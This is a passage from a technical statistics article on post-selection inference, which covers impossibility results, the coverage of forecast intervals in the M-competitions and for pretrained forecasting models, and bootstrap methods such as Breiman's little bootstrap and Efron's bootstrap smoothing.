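Keeping the selected model and correcting its interval is harder than it looks, as the econometricians Hannes Leeb and Benedikt Pötscher showed in *Model Selection and Inference* (2005) and *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?* (2006). The analyst has to work out how the estimate behaves after selection and replace the usual limits with ones that account for that behavior.

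After selection, the estimate comes sometimes from one model and sometimes from another, so its distribution is generally not normal and can have two peaks. The distribution also depends on the true coefficients, which the analyst does not know. If the analyst substitutes estimates for them, the resulting distribution converges to the correct one for any fixed true values as the data accumulate, but not uniformly. At every sample size, there are true values for which the estimated distribution is badly wrong.

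The coefficients that cause trouble are about as large as their standard errors, which shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Suppose the standard error of the price coefficient is exactly $1/\sqrt n$. Then a coefficient of 0.2 with 100 observations and a coefficient of 0.02 with 10,000 observations both have $\gamma = 2$. In both cases the 10% test drops price 36% of the time, and coverage is 70%.

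The analyst cannot find out that $\gamma$ is 2, because the estimate of $\gamma$ is the t statistic, whose standard deviation is about 1 at any sample size. A t statistic of 1 is plausible whether $\gamma$ is 0 or 2, yet coverage is 92% if $\gamma$ is 0 and 70% if it is 2. Claeskens and Hjort (2026) state more generally in *Focused Information Criteria* that, in the large-sample theory for such small coefficients, the analyst can consistently estimate everything except the scaled coefficient.

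Real coefficients stay fixed as a firm collects more data. A coefficient of 0.2 has $\gamma = 20$ with 10,000 observations, so any sensible rule keeps it. The formula with $1/\sqrt n$ describes which coefficients are at risk of being dropped at the analyst's sample size. More data narrow that range and move it closer to zero, but the analyst still can't tell whether any of the true coefficients lie inside it.

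The 2006 paper gives lower bounds on the error of any consistent estimator of the distribution after selection by AIC. Over true coefficients within a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$ of a model that omits one variable, the worst-case probability that the estimator is wrong by more than some fixed amount stays at or above $2(1-\Phi(\sqrt2))$, about 16%, however large the sample. For the distribution given that one particular model was selected, the worst-case probability tends to 1.

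Leeb and Pötscher prove this for linear regression with normal errors, including for linear predictors such as a regression's point forecast. They see no reason to expect better from models with dependent data. The bounds also hold for estimators that use random numbers, so "no resampling procedure whatsoever can alleviate the problem". The exception is when the estimate of interest is uncorrelated with the estimates of the doubtful coefficients, as when $\rho = 0$ in the advertising example. *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?* (2007) extends the impossibility result to the distribution over all possible selections.

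#### Consistent selection

BIC is consistent, meaning that it finds a true model among the candidates given enough data. The 2005 paper calls it a myth that the analyst can therefore ignore the selection step. For fixed coefficients, the estimate after BIC selection has the usual normal distribution in the limit, but at any finite sample size its distribution can be far from normal.

In the advertising example with known noise variance, the t statistic for price has to exceed $\sqrt2 = 1.41$ for the model to include price under AIC. Under BIC it has to exceed $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is 2.15 with 100 observations and 3.03 with 10,000. With $\rho = 0.8$, the lowest coverage of the nominal 95% interval over all values of $\gamma$ is as follows.

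| Rule | 100 observations | 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 73% | 73% |
| BIC | 55% | 31% |

BIC becomes worse with more data because its threshold for keeping a variable rises. It more often drops variables whose coefficients are two or three standard errors from zero, and each omission shifts the advertising estimate by as many standard errors as before. AIC has a fixed threshold, so its worst case stays the same.

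Valid intervals are still possible, as Leeb and Pötscher note. In the advertising example, the full-model interval $I$ has exactly 95% coverage whatever the price effect, provided the firm always uses it. Leeb and Pötscher's result means that an analyst who uses the selected model's estimate cannot reliably learn that estimate's distribution from the data. A valid interval around the estimate has to be wide enough for unfavourable values of $\gamma$, so it is wider than necessary for most others.

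### Models that fit equally well and disagree

A wrong model can still fit the data well. Copas and Eguchi (2018), in *Strong model dependence in statistical analysis*, examined how much the answers from well-fitting models can differ. One of their examples is a standard data set that records body fat percentage and 13 other measurements, such as age, height and abdominal circumference, for 251 men. The 13 measurements give 8,191 possible regressions with at least one predictor, and 1,473 of these pass an F test against the full regression at the 5% level.

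Copas and Eguchi used these regressions to estimate the mean body fat of men with the same measurements as the first man in the data. Two of the acceptable models have four predictors each, and both include the circumferences of the chest, abdomen and wrist. With age as the fourth predictor, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is 13.67 to 15.84. With height instead, it is 15.98 to 17.45. The intervals do not overlap, and Copas and Eguchi see no substantive reason to prefer one model to the other. Giving the two models equal weight produces an interval of 13.87 to 17.52, nearly as wide as the full range covered by the two separate intervals.

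Their other example estimates the risk of heart disease at the third of four blood pressure levels, using data on 1,329 people. A logistic model in which the log odds rise by equal steps between levels fits well and gives an interval of about 7.7% to 11.9%. A model in which only the highest level carries extra risk also passes the chi-squared test, but gives about 4.6% to 7.2%. The third level's data alone give about 6.0% to 13.6%.

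Copas and Eguchi prove that, for large samples, the intervals from all acceptable models together cover a range at least $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the interval from the most general model. The proof assumes that the analyst is willing to consider any smooth simplification of the general model, and that the test of fit and the intervals both use the 5% level.

The factor comes from a trade-off between narrowness and bias. If a simpler model's standard error is a fraction $s$ of the general model's, its 95% interval extends $1.96s$ of the general model's standard errors either side of its centre. A 5% test of the quantity of interest alone lets that centre move up to $1.96\sqrt{1-s^2}$ of these standard errors from the general model's estimate before rejecting the simpler model. The far end of the interval can therefore lie up to $1.96(s + \sqrt{1-s^2})$ standard errors from the general model's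 estimate. This distance is largest when $s^2 = 1/2$, where the bracket equals $\sqrt2$. An ordinary F or chi-squared test checks the fit in every direction at once, so it is less sensitive to an error in this quantity and allows even more movement. In the body-fat data, the intervals from all 1,473 acceptable regressions together span 13.14 to 18.39, 1.7 times the width of the full-regression interval.

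Analysts usually like simpler models because they give narrower intervals. Copas and Eguchi argue that a good fit alone does not justify the narrower interval, and that the analyst needs information from outside the data to prefer one acceptable model to another. In their view, formal selection and averaging only partly solve the problem, because the answer still depends on the analyst's choice of criterion or prior probabilities.

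### From coefficients to forecasts

These are all confidence intervals, and bad centring does less harm to prediction intervals. For example, the two body-fat models would give overlapping prediction intervals for an individual man's body fat.

The size of the difference depends on how precisely the analyst has estimated the mean. Let $\theta$ be the firm's mean sales next month, with $\rho = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 2$ as before, and suppose the standard error of the full model's estimate is one fifth of the noise standard deviation $\sigma$. Dropping price from the model shifts the forecast by $1.6 \times 0.2\sigma = 0.32\sigma$. The 95% confidence interval then covers the mean 24% of the time, but the 95% prediction interval still covers actual sales about 94% of the time. If the standard error is as large as $\sigma$, as it may be with a short record or a plan well outside past experience,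 the shift is $1.6\sigma$ and the prediction interval's coverage falls to about 72%.

Leeb, in *Conditional Predictive Inference Post Model Selection*, gives conditions under which prediction intervals after selection are approximately valid. The setting is a linear regression with normal data, a selection rule based on a variant of generalised cross-validation, and predictor values that are themselves random. The interval is approximately valid and short except with a probability smaller than

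$$C_1\,\#M\,\exp\!\big(-C_2\,(n-|M|)\big),$$

where $\#M$ is the number of candidate models, $|M|$ is the number of parameters in the largest, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The bound holds for all the data-generating processes considered, including those with coefficients of order $1/\sqrt n$.

This does not contradict the impossibility results, because a prediction interval requires only the total size of the selected model's forecast errors, not the distribution of its coefficients. When the new predictor values come from the same population as the old ones, the effect of an omitted variable varies between new observations and behaves like additional noise. Errors on held-out data measure this total error, including the part due to choosing the wrong model. Splitting the data can therefore help with forecasting even where it does not help with a confidence interval.

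The conditions are demanding, however. The logarithm of the number of candidate models must be small relative to $n - |M|$. For a search through every subset of 40 predictors with 50 observations, the logarithm is about 28 while $n - |M|$ can be as small as 10, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. A sales series with a trend also violates the assumption about the predictors, because next year's time index lies outside the range of past values.

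## Measured coverage of forecast intervals

A sales series with a trend violates Leeb's assumptions, but a forecaster can still measure coverage directly. The forecaster holds back the end of the series, fits a model to the rest, and counts how many of the held-back values fall inside the intervals. Researchers have done this for thousands of business and economic series, and nominal 95% intervals have usually contained 70% to 90% of the held-back values.

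### The M-competition series

The 1982 M-competition compared forecasting methods on 1,001 business and economic series. In *Confidence Intervals*, Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987) checked the intervals those methods produced. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to the nominal share during the fitting period, but much higher during the forecast period for the great majority of series, horizons and methods. The good result during fitting is weak evidence of quality, because interval widths are usually calculated from those same fitting errors.

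Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, measured coverage on the same series. He used versions of exponential smoothing, which weights recent values more heavily than old ones, in which the trend flattens out over time. He held back the last 6 values of each annual series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series. He built the intervals at each horizon by multiplying the standard deviation of the fitting errors at that horizon by the usual normal quantile. The nominal 95% intervals contained 78.2% of the held-back values, and the 90% intervals contained 72.7%.

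The 95% intervals contained 86% of actual values one step ahead, 72% six steps ahead, and between 74% and 79% at longer horizons. Coverage probably rose after step six because the annual series drop out at that point, and these had the worst coverage in a subset of 111 series that Gardner examined in more detail.

| Frequency | Series | Average observations fitted | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
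| Annual | 20 | 20 | 63% |
| Quarterly | 23 | 38 | 72% |
| Monthly | 68 | 68 | 80% |

Series with fewer than 20 fitted observations had 57% coverage. Coverage was about 80% for series with 20 to 29 observations, and no better for those with more than 60. Parameter error and the optimism from model selection both shrink as data accumulate, so something else probably contributes to the shortfall in the longer series. The comparison is imperfect because most of the longer series are monthly and were forecast up to 18 steps ahead.

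As a remedy, Gardner replaced the multiplier 1.96 with 4.47. By Chebyshev's inequality, an interval that wide contains at least 95% of outcomes for any error distribution with a known finite variance. These intervals were 2.3 times as wide as the normal intervals and contained 96.4% of the later values. With normal errors and a correct variance, they would have contained more than 99.99%. If the errors were normal but their real standard deviation was 1.6 times the measured one, the normal intervals would contain 78% of the later values, as they did, and the wide intervals would contain 99.5%. The wide intervals contained fewer than that, so some errors were far larger than a uniform increase in the standard deviation would produce. Chatfield objects that 95% intervals widened in this way may be too wide to be of much practical use.

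### Automatic selection from many candidates

Gardner worked with one family of models, while Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2000) automated the choice among many in *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods*. According to Hyndman's *Automatic time series forecasting*, the software fits whichever of 30 exponential smoothing methods suit the data, keeps the one with the lowest AIC, and computes naive intervals from that model's equations.

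The team applied the procedure to the M-competition series and to the 3,003 series of the later M3 competition. In the 2002 version of the paper, nominal 95% intervals from the selected models contained between 71% and 87% of the actual values, according to Hyndman's summary in *Prediction intervals too narrow*.

freerangestats.info's *Forecast Combination* (2016) repeated the test on the M3 series with later software. It used the `ets` function, which selects an exponential smoothing model, and `auto.arima`, which selects an ARIMA model. ARIMA models combine autoregression with terms for past noise and, if the series has no fixed level, describe its changes instead of its values.

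| Method | Coverage of 80% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| `ets` | 75% | 90% |
| `auto.arima` | 74% | 88% |
| Widest range of the two | 83% | 94% |

Each interval in the last row runs from the lower of the two lower limits to the higher of the two upper limits. The better coverage of these intervals is consistent with the idea that disagreement between models helps predict forecast error, although any widening would have improved coverage.

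The post also reports better coverage for longer forecast periods, and attributes this to future noise outweighing the error from a wrong model. But the calculation groups series by the total number of steps forecast, which is 6 for annual series and 18 for monthly ones. The pattern may therefore arise only because the annual series are short, as in Gardner's results.

### Neural networks on the airline series

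Faraway and Chatfield (1998) fitted neural networks of several sizes to a monthly series of airline passenger numbers. Chatfield reports that the standard deviation of the one-step-ahead errors was typically about twice as large in the test period as in the fitting period. If the errors are normal and centred on zero, a nominal 95% interval based on the fitting errors would contain about 67% of outcomes in the test period.

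The ratio was larger for networks with more parameters, which fitted better but forecast worse. A change in passenger behaviour would have affected small and large networks alike, so the pattern suggests overfitting. The evidence comes from a single series, however, so the doubling is not a general estimate.

### Software and pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

The newest measurements also cover pretrained forecasting models, which are neural networks that learn from a large collection of series and then forecast a new one without being fitted to it. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model. It predicts quantiles directly, from the 1% to the 99% quantile, so its intervals need no formula and no assumption of normal errors.

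*Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared such models with automatic selection software on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, a later contest with 100,000 series. Each method forecast the official 18-month test period. The intervals had a nominal level of 80% because the lowest and highest quantiles that Google's TimesFM-3 produces are 10% and 90%.

| Method | How it treats a new series | Coverage of 80% intervals |
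|---|---|---|
| Theta | Applies one fixed method | 72.3% |
| AutoARIMA | Selects and fits a model | 77.9% |
| AutoETS | Selects and fits a model | 78.4% |
| TimesFM-3 | Pretrained | 76.1% |
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 78.3% |
| Chronos-Bolt | Pretrained | 80.0% |
| TiRex | Pretrained | 80.1% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 81.2% |

Automatic selection loses only about two percentage points of coverage here, much less than in the older studies. The series are long, with a median of 281 observations for fitting, which favours methods that estimate a model from each series. Chronos-Bolt may also have an advantage, since the training data for the original Chronos models included the M4 monthly series, except for the test period.

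The problem also looks smaller at the 80% level. On the M3 series, the `auto.arima` intervals missed 1.3 times as often as they should have at the 80% level and 2.4 times as often at the 95% level. Heavy-tailed noise can hide a shortfall at the 80% level. If the noise follows a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the forecaster knows its variance exactly, a normal 80% interval contains 89% of outcomes, nine points more than it should, while a normal 95% interval contains 96%.

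*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception to the general pattern of overconfidence. It measured the coverage of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals on six data sets, including hourly counts of reviews, daily sales and glucose readings every five minutes. ARIMA models selected by software produced intervals that were too wide on every data set except monthly patent counts, where every method was overconfident. Most of the series were far longer than typical business records, at up to 13,000 time steps, so selection and parameter error could do less harm. The normal assumption is also a plausible cause of the excess width, because pretrained models given a normal output distribution were consistently underconfident too.

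The five pretrained models in that study were not systematically over- or underconfident over short horizons. Some can forecast only a limited number of steps at once, and forecast further ahead by treating their own forecasts as new observations. All the models that did this were overconfident at long horizons. With one way of doing this, in blocks of 16 or 32 steps, the average share of outcomes that fell inside the intervals was often more than 15 percentage points too low.

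### What a shortfall in coverage cannot identify

Misses on real series reflect the combined effect of noise, parameter error, selection and change in the process. Several results above show that coverage can be poor with little or no selection. Gardner's forecasts came from one family of models. Theta uses a fixed method for every series and had the lowest coverage on the M4 sample. TimesFM-3 does no selection or fitting on the series it forecasts, yet its intervals contained fewer outcomes than AutoARIMA's. The gap between 95% and 78% in the M-competition therefore cannot be used to estimate how much selection alone reduces coverage.

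Some of the misses occur because the process changes. In one of Gardner's examples, the trend of a quarterly series changed sharply after the forecasts began, and the normal intervals contained three of the eight later values.

A change before the forecasts begin can instead make intervals too wide. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated series whose level jumped partway through the fitting period by ten times the standard deviation of the noise. The jump inflated the estimated variance, and 80% intervals from the classical methods, including AutoARIMA and AutoETS, contained between 97% and almost 100% of outcomes. In a collection of real series, excess coverage from past breaks can offset a shortfall from model selection, so average coverage may look satisfactory even though few individual intervals have the right width.

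Non-normal noise is easier to check, because a forecaster can draw future errors from the model's own residuals instead of a normal distribution. In a freerangestats.info test on the M3 series, this slightly reduced coverage of the 95% intervals, from 90% to 88% for `ets` and from 88% to 86% for `auto.arima`, so the shape of the noise was probably not the main problem in those series. This resampling keeps the selected model fixed, unlike bagged exponential smoothing, which repeats the selection on resampled series. It also uses residuals that are already too small if the search has overfitted.

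### Simulations with a known process

Simulation removes the other causes, because the researcher controls the noise and keeps the process constant. For each known process, Ebrahim and colleagues generated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations) and forecast the next 12 values. The table gives the coverage of nominal 80% intervals, averaged over the four lengths, for three processes with normal noise and no breaks.

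| Process | AutoARIMA | AutoETS | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order autoregression | 78% | 85% | 82% |
| ARIMA with one term of each kind and a drift | 71% | 62% | 70% |
| Exponential smoothing with trend and seasonality | 72% | 69% | 82% |

In the first two rows, the true process is among AutoARIMA's candidates, so parameter error and selection together cause its coverage shortfalls of 2 and 9 points. Selection may not account for most of the 9 points, since TimesFM-3 does no better on the same series.

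AutoETS had 69% coverage in the third row even though its candidate set contains the true model. For the series with 24 observations (two seasonal cycles), it chose a model without seasonality every time. Its average error at that length was 2.7 times that of repeating the values from a year earlier. A selection rule can choose a wrong model because there are too few data to support the right one.

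Comparing a selected model with the true model structure fitted to the same series separates the effect of selection from that of parameter error. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* made this comparison on 10,000 simulated series from an ARIMA process, fitting models to 90 observations and forecasting the next 10. One set of forecasts came from a model with the correct number of terms and differences, so only the parameters had to be estimated. For the other set, `auto.arima` chose the structure from the data. Coverage was just below the nominal 80% and 95% with the known structure and noticeably lower after selection, and the gap grew with the horizon.

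The author suspects that the choice of differencing, meaning whether to model changes or levels, causes most of the undercoverage at long horizons, and a calculation supports this. In the simulated process, a shock moves the level permanently, and the standard deviation of the forecast error grows from $\sigma$ one step ahead to $8.4\sigma$ ten steps ahead. Suppose the software instead picks a model in levels that slowly returns to a mean, with 95% of the long-lasting part of a shock surviving each step. That model gives the same standard deviation one step ahead but only $6.9\sigma$ ten steps ahead. Its nominal 95% interval at step ten contains the outcome at most 89% of the time, even if it is centred correctly.

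Ebrahim and colleagues made a similar comparison of point forecast accuracy. On three non-seasonal ARIMA processes with 24 observations, AutoARIMA's average error was 10% to 14% larger than that of a model with the true structure and estimated parameters. Errors that much larger would lower the coverage of an 80% interval to about 75% if its width stayed the same. The actual effect could be larger or smaller, because selection also changes the width. On seasonal data, AutoARIMA did better relative to TimesFM-3 when the series were longer, but its intervals still got worse as the horizon grew. In a separate run with 48-step forecasts, coverage of its 80% intervals averaged 76% over the first 12 steps and 72% over steps 25 to 48.

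## Repeating the whole selection procedure on resampled data

A researcher simulating a known process can generate thousands of data sets to see how model selection affects forecasts, but a forecaster has only one data set. The bootstrap, introduced by the statistician Bradley Efron in 1979, makes up for this by drawing artificial data sets, called resamples, at random from the real one. Repeating the whole model search on each resample gives an idea of how much the chosen model and its forecast would vary from one data set to another.

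### The algorithm

Suppose a firm has records of sales, advertising, price and several other variables for 100 stores and wants a 95% prediction interval for sales at a new store. For independent observations like these, the procedure has five steps.

1. Draw 100 stores at random with replacement. Some stores appear more than once in this resample, and about 37 do not appear at all.
2. Rerun on the resample every choice that depended on the data. If the analyst removed outliers by a rule, chose between sales and log sales, and then selected variables by AIC, the program does all three again in the same order.
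3. Estimate the parameters of whichever model this produces.
4. Forecast sales at the new store, add a random draw of noise, and convert the result to the original units if the model is for log sales.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are 1,000 values. The 25th smallest and the 25th largest are the limits of the interval.

The collected values vary because of noise, parameter error and the choice of model, three of the four sources of error on Hyndman's list. The procedure does not account for the fourth, changes in the process after the data end. Dependent data, such as a monthly series, need a different resampling method.

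Drawing the noise in step 4 needs care because an overfitted model's residuals are too small. In a comment published with Efron (2014), *Estimation and Accuracy After Model Selection*, Politis prefers predictive residuals, which measure each observation's distance from a fit that leaves it out. Politis says these partly correct the undercoverage of bootstrap prediction intervals that statisticians had noticed by the 1980s. As in cross-validation, each fit that leaves out an observation has to repeat the selection too.

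A common mistake is to skip step 2, so that each resample changes only the parameters of the model already chosen. In the example with 50 observations and 40 noise predictors, an analyst might generate artificial data from the equation with the five selected predictors and re-estimate its coefficients each time. The noise variance in these artificial data is $0.68\sigma^2$, and the simulated forecast errors have a variance of $0.75\sigma^2$, the same as the regression formula gives. The interval still covers only about 85% of new observations, because the simulation makes the same false assumption as the formula.

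Rerunning the selection on data generated from the selected model does not fully solve the problem either. According to Politis, the procedure will then select the same model too often, and drawing whole observations, as in step 1, avoids this. To resample residuals anyway, an analyst can first draw whole observations to estimate how often each model is selected, then use those probabilities to choose the model that generates each artificial data set. In Efron's example of the danger of generating data from an estimate, an analyst has one observation $y$ and estimates its mean by $y/2$. Resampling around $y$ gives estimates centred on $y/2$, as it should, but resampling around $y/2$ gives estimates centred on $y/4$.

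### Early versions

Efron and Gong (1983) repeated a search in this way for data on 155 patients with hepatitis. The original analysis had screened 19 measurements and kept four to predict which patients would die. When they repeated the screening on 500 resamples, none of the four was kept in more than 60% of them.

Julian Faraway extended the idea to whole regression analyses in *On the Cost of Data Analysis* (1992). The paper treats each step, such as selecting variables, transforming the response or checking the residuals, as a function that turns one regression model into another. An analysis is then a sequence of these functions, which a computer can apply to a resample as easily as to the original data.

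Medical statisticians use a similar approach to estimate how well a prediction model will work on new patients. *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods* (2021) used 2,000 resamples for each estimate and included variable selection and tuning in the repeated procedure. One of its estimators, called .632+, exploits the patients whom each resample leaves out. It combines the accuracy on the original data, $\theta_{app}$, with the accuracy on the omitted patients, $\theta_{out}$:

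$$\theta_{.632+} = (1-w)\,\theta_{app} + w\,\theta_{out}, \qquad w = \frac{0.632}{1 - 0.368R}.$$

$R$ measures overfitting as the drop from $\theta_{app}$ to $\theta_{out}$ divided by the drop from $\theta_{app}$ to the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy here is the C-statistic, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, which is 0.5 for random guessing. If a model scores 0.85 on the data used to fit it and 0.70 on omitted patients, $R$ is 0.43, $w$ is 0.75 and the estimate is 0.74.

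### Resamples with too much structure

Unlike a new data set, a resample carries over the noise in the original data as if it were a real pattern. Suppose a worthless predictor has a t statistic of 1.2 in the original data. Its t statistic would vary around zero in new data sets, but it varies around 1.2 in the resamples. Over many original data sets, the t statistic of a worthless predictor therefore has a variance of about 2 in the resamples, instead of 1. AIC selects 16% of such predictors in the original data and about 32% in a resample. With 40 noise predictors, that is about 6 variables in the original data and 13 in a typical resample.

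Breiman analyzed what he called the conditional bootstrap, which fits the regression with all the variables and adds fresh noise to its fitted values. When the predictors are orthogonal and unrelated to the response, its estimate of the error in the fitted values is the same on average for the best subset of any size, so it cannot help decide how many variables to keep. In the example with 40 predictors, the estimate is $40\sigma^2$, summed over the observations, while the true error is $19.4\sigma^2$ for the best five predictors and zero for a model with none. For the five-variable model, the estimate implies a forecast error variance of $1.8\sigma^2$. The true value is $1.39\sigma^2$, so an interval based on the estimate would be about 14% too wide.

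#### The little bootstrap

Breiman's alternative was to add a small amount of extra noise to the original responses and see how closely the selected model follows it. The analyst estimates the noise variance $\hat\sigma^2$ from the full regression on all $p$ candidates. The analyst then adds an independent normal error $\tilde\varepsilon_i$ with standard deviation $t\hat\sigma$ to each response, repeats the search, and records the fitted values $\hat y_i^{\text{full}}$ of the full regression and $\hat y_i^{\text{sel}}$ of the selected subset. After several repetitions, the estimated degrees of freedom are

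$$\widehat{\mathrm{df}} = p - \frac{1}{t^2\hat\sigma^2}\,\operatorname{average}\Big[\sum_i \tilde\varepsilon_i\,\big(\hat y_i^{\text{full}} - \hat y_i^{\text{sel}}\big)\Big],$$

and the estimated error on new data at the same predictor values is $\mathrm{RSS} + 2\hat\sigma^2\,\widehat{\mathrm{df}}$. This is Breiman's formula written in terms of the degrees of freedom that measure optimism. If the analyst had fixed a subset of $k$ variables beforehand, the average would be about $(p-k)t^2\hat\sigma^2$ and the formula would give $k$. A search follows the added noise more closely, and the estimate rises accordingly.

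A small $t$ makes the estimate nearly unbiased but more variable. Breiman recommended values between 0.6 and 0.8 and found that 40 repetitions were enough.

Breiman's simulations used backward elimination on 40 candidate variables, with a noise variance of 1. Error is the squared distance between the fitted values and the true means, summed over the observations. With 600 observations and three strong variables, the models that $C_p$ selected had an average error of 24.1, but $C_p$ estimated it at −5.8. The little bootstrap selected models with an average error of 5.1 and estimated it at 2.8. The best model in each backward elimination sequence had an average error of 3.1.

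With 21 weak variables, the little bootstrap no longer selected better models than $C_p$. Its models had an average error of 37.8, slightly worse than the 35.1 for $C_p$. Its error estimate of 32.0 was still far more realistic than the 6.6 from $C_p$.

The method estimates the average squared error of a selected model but does not give an interval. Breiman doubted that confidence intervals for coefficients made sense after selection, partly because it is unclear what the interval for a deleted variable would be. This objection is weaker for forecasts, since every candidate model produces a forecast.

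### The cholesterol data

Efron applied the repeated search to the mean response at given predictor values, a quantity that every candidate model can estimate. The data come from a trial in which 164 men took cholestyramine, a drug meant to lower cholesterol, for an average of seven years. The response is the decrease in each man's cholesterol, and the predictor is his compliance, the proportion of the intended dose he took, transformed to be roughly standard normal. The candidates were polynomials in compliance of degree one to six, and the cubic had the lowest $C_p$.

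Efron then drew 4,000 resamples of 164 men, recalculated $C_p$ for all six polynomials on each, and refitted the one with the lowest value. The last two columns of the table describe the estimates for one man, Subject 1, in the resamples where each degree was chosen.

| Degree | Share of resamples | Mean estimate, Subject 1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 19% | −13.7 | 3.6 |
| Quadratic | 12% | −3.7 | 3.5 |
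| Cubic | 34% | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Quartic | 8% | −1.3 | 5.3 |
| Quintic | 21% | −3.8 | 4.5 |
| Sextic | 6% | −3.6 | 5.0 |

The procedure selected the cubic most often, but in only a third of the resamples. The cubic fitted to the original data gave Subject 1 an expected decrease of 2.71, higher than 76% of the 4,000 resampled estimates. His estimate is high partly because the cubic tends to give him higher values than the other degrees do, and the procedure happened to select it on the original data.

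The 4,000 estimates have a standard deviation of 8.02. Based on the figures in the table, about two thirds of their variance comes from differences between the six polynomials' average estimates. Without those differences, the standard deviation would have been about 4.7.

#### Averaging the estimates

An estimate made after model selection can jump when the data change slightly, because the procedure selects a different model. Efron's remedy is to report the average of the 4,000 estimates instead of the single estimate from the original data. Forecasters call this bagging, and Efron calls it bootstrap smoothing. For Subject 1 the average is −2.65. If the data changed slightly, the procedure would select a different polynomial in a few resamples, so the average would move only a little.

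Efron compares three 95% confidence intervals for Subject 1's expected decrease, all of which allow for the selection.

| Interval | Construction | Limits | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original estimate ± 1.96 × 8.02 | −13.0 to 18.4 | 31.4 |
| Percentile | Middle 95% of the 4,000 estimates | −17.8 to 13.5 | 31.3 |
| Smoothed | Average ± 1.96 × its own standard error | −13.3 to 8.0 | 21.3 |

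The standard interval has roughly the right width but is centred on the unstable estimate of 2.71. The percentile interval needs no central estimate. The smoothed interval is a third shorter for this man, which is an unusually large gain. Across all 164 men, the median ratio of the smoothed estimate's standard error to the unsmoothed estimate's was 0.91.

Efron compares these results with the naive calculation for all 164 men. The smoothed standard error was usually larger, with a median ratio of 1.52 to the naive one, so the naive interval was typically about two thirds as wide.

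A prediction interval for one man's decrease would change much less. The $C_p$ calculation used a noise standard deviation of 22. Combining that with an estimation error of 8 gives 23.4, which is 6% more than the noise alone. The noise was smaller among men with low compliance, and if its standard deviation were 11, the estimation error would add 24%.

### The standard error of the average

The smoothed interval requires a standard error for the average. The direct approach is to draw resamples from each resample and calculate an average from each set, but drawing 1,000 resamples from each of 1,000 resamples would mean a million searches. Efron found a formula that uses only the original set of resamples.

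Let $N_{ij}$ be the number of times that man $j$ appears in resample $i$, let $t_i$ be the estimate from that resample, and let $B$ be the number of resamples. For each man, the analyst calculates the covariance between his count and the estimate,

$$\operatorname{cov}_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(N_{ij} - \bar N_j\big)\big(t_i - \bar t\big),$$

where bars denote averages over resamples. The standard error of the average is then

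$$\widetilde{\mathrm{sd}} = \sqrt{\sum_j \operatorname{cov}_j^2}.$$

A man's covariance is large and positive if the estimate tends to be higher in resamples that include him several times. It measures how fast the average would change if he had slightly more weight in the data. An estimate that depends heavily on particular men would probably differ in another sample of men, so its standard error is large.

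The sample mean is a simple case for checking the formula. If $t_i$ is the mean of resample $i$, then $\operatorname{cov}_j = (x_j - \bar x)/n$, and the formula gives $\sqrt{\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2}/n$. This is the usual standard error of a mean, except that the variance is computed with divisor $n$ instead of $n-1$.

The argument requires the average to change smoothly with the weights, so it does not apply to the original estimate, which jumps from one model to another. The formula captures only the part of the variation in $t_i$ that is linear in the counts, so its result cannot exceed the standard deviation of the $t_i$. Selection adds variation that is not linear in the counts, and smoothing reduces the standard error by removing it.

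The formula needs many resamples, because chance covariances between counts and estimates inflate the sum. *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests* (Wager, Hastie and Efron, 2013) shows that the estimated variance is too large by about $n/B$ times the variance of the $t_i$, and suggests subtracting that amount. For Subject 1, the excess is about 2.6 with 4,000 resamples, against an estimated variance of about 29. With 500 resamples it would be about 21, making the uncorrected variance nearly twice what it should be.

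Efron also tested the formula on 39 supernovae, using the lasso to predict their brightness from ten spectral measurements. The lasso kept seven measurements on the original data, but it kept exactly seven in only 18% of the resamples. A full second level of resampling gave standard errors on average 7.5% larger than the formula's.

Smoothing has the drawback that the final estimate no longer comes from a single model. Gelman and Vehtari remark in their comment on the paper that a single model is easier to explain and sometimes gives similar predictions. It is also unclear what the smoothed interval covers, because Efron's calculations describe how the average varies around its own long-run value and do not account for any gap between that value and the true mean.

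### How well the smoothed interval covers the truth

Wang, Sherwood and Li, also commenting on Efron's paper, simulated four kinds of regression with several selection methods. The smoothed 95% intervals covered the true value 93% to 98% of the time, and the percentile intervals 95% to 99%. The smoothed intervals were 2% to 19% shorter than the percentile ones.

These simulations leave out the most damaging cases, which are effects around two standard errors from zero. In the linear regression, the three real effects had coefficients about seven standard errors from zero, so any reasonable rule would have kept them. Kabaila and Wijethunga (2016), in *Confidence intervals centered on bootstrap smoothed estimators*, also object that the results are averaged over values of the explanatory variables, which can hide low coverage at some of those values.

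Kabaila and Wijethunga instead derived exact formulas for the choice between two nested regressions with a known noise variance, as in the advertising example. As before, $\rho$ is the correlation between the estimates of the advertising and price effects, and $\gamma$ is the true price coefficient in standard errors. Its estimate $\hat\gamma$ is the t statistic for price, and $d$ is the critical value of the test, 1.645 at the 10% level.

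Dropping price shifts the advertising estimate by $\rho\hat\gamma$ standard errors. With unlimited resamples, the smoothed estimate shifts by $\rho k(\hat\gamma)$ instead, where

$$k(\gamma) = \phi(d+\gamma) - \phi(d-\gamma) + \gamma\,[\Phi(d-\gamma) - \Phi(-d-\gamma)],$$

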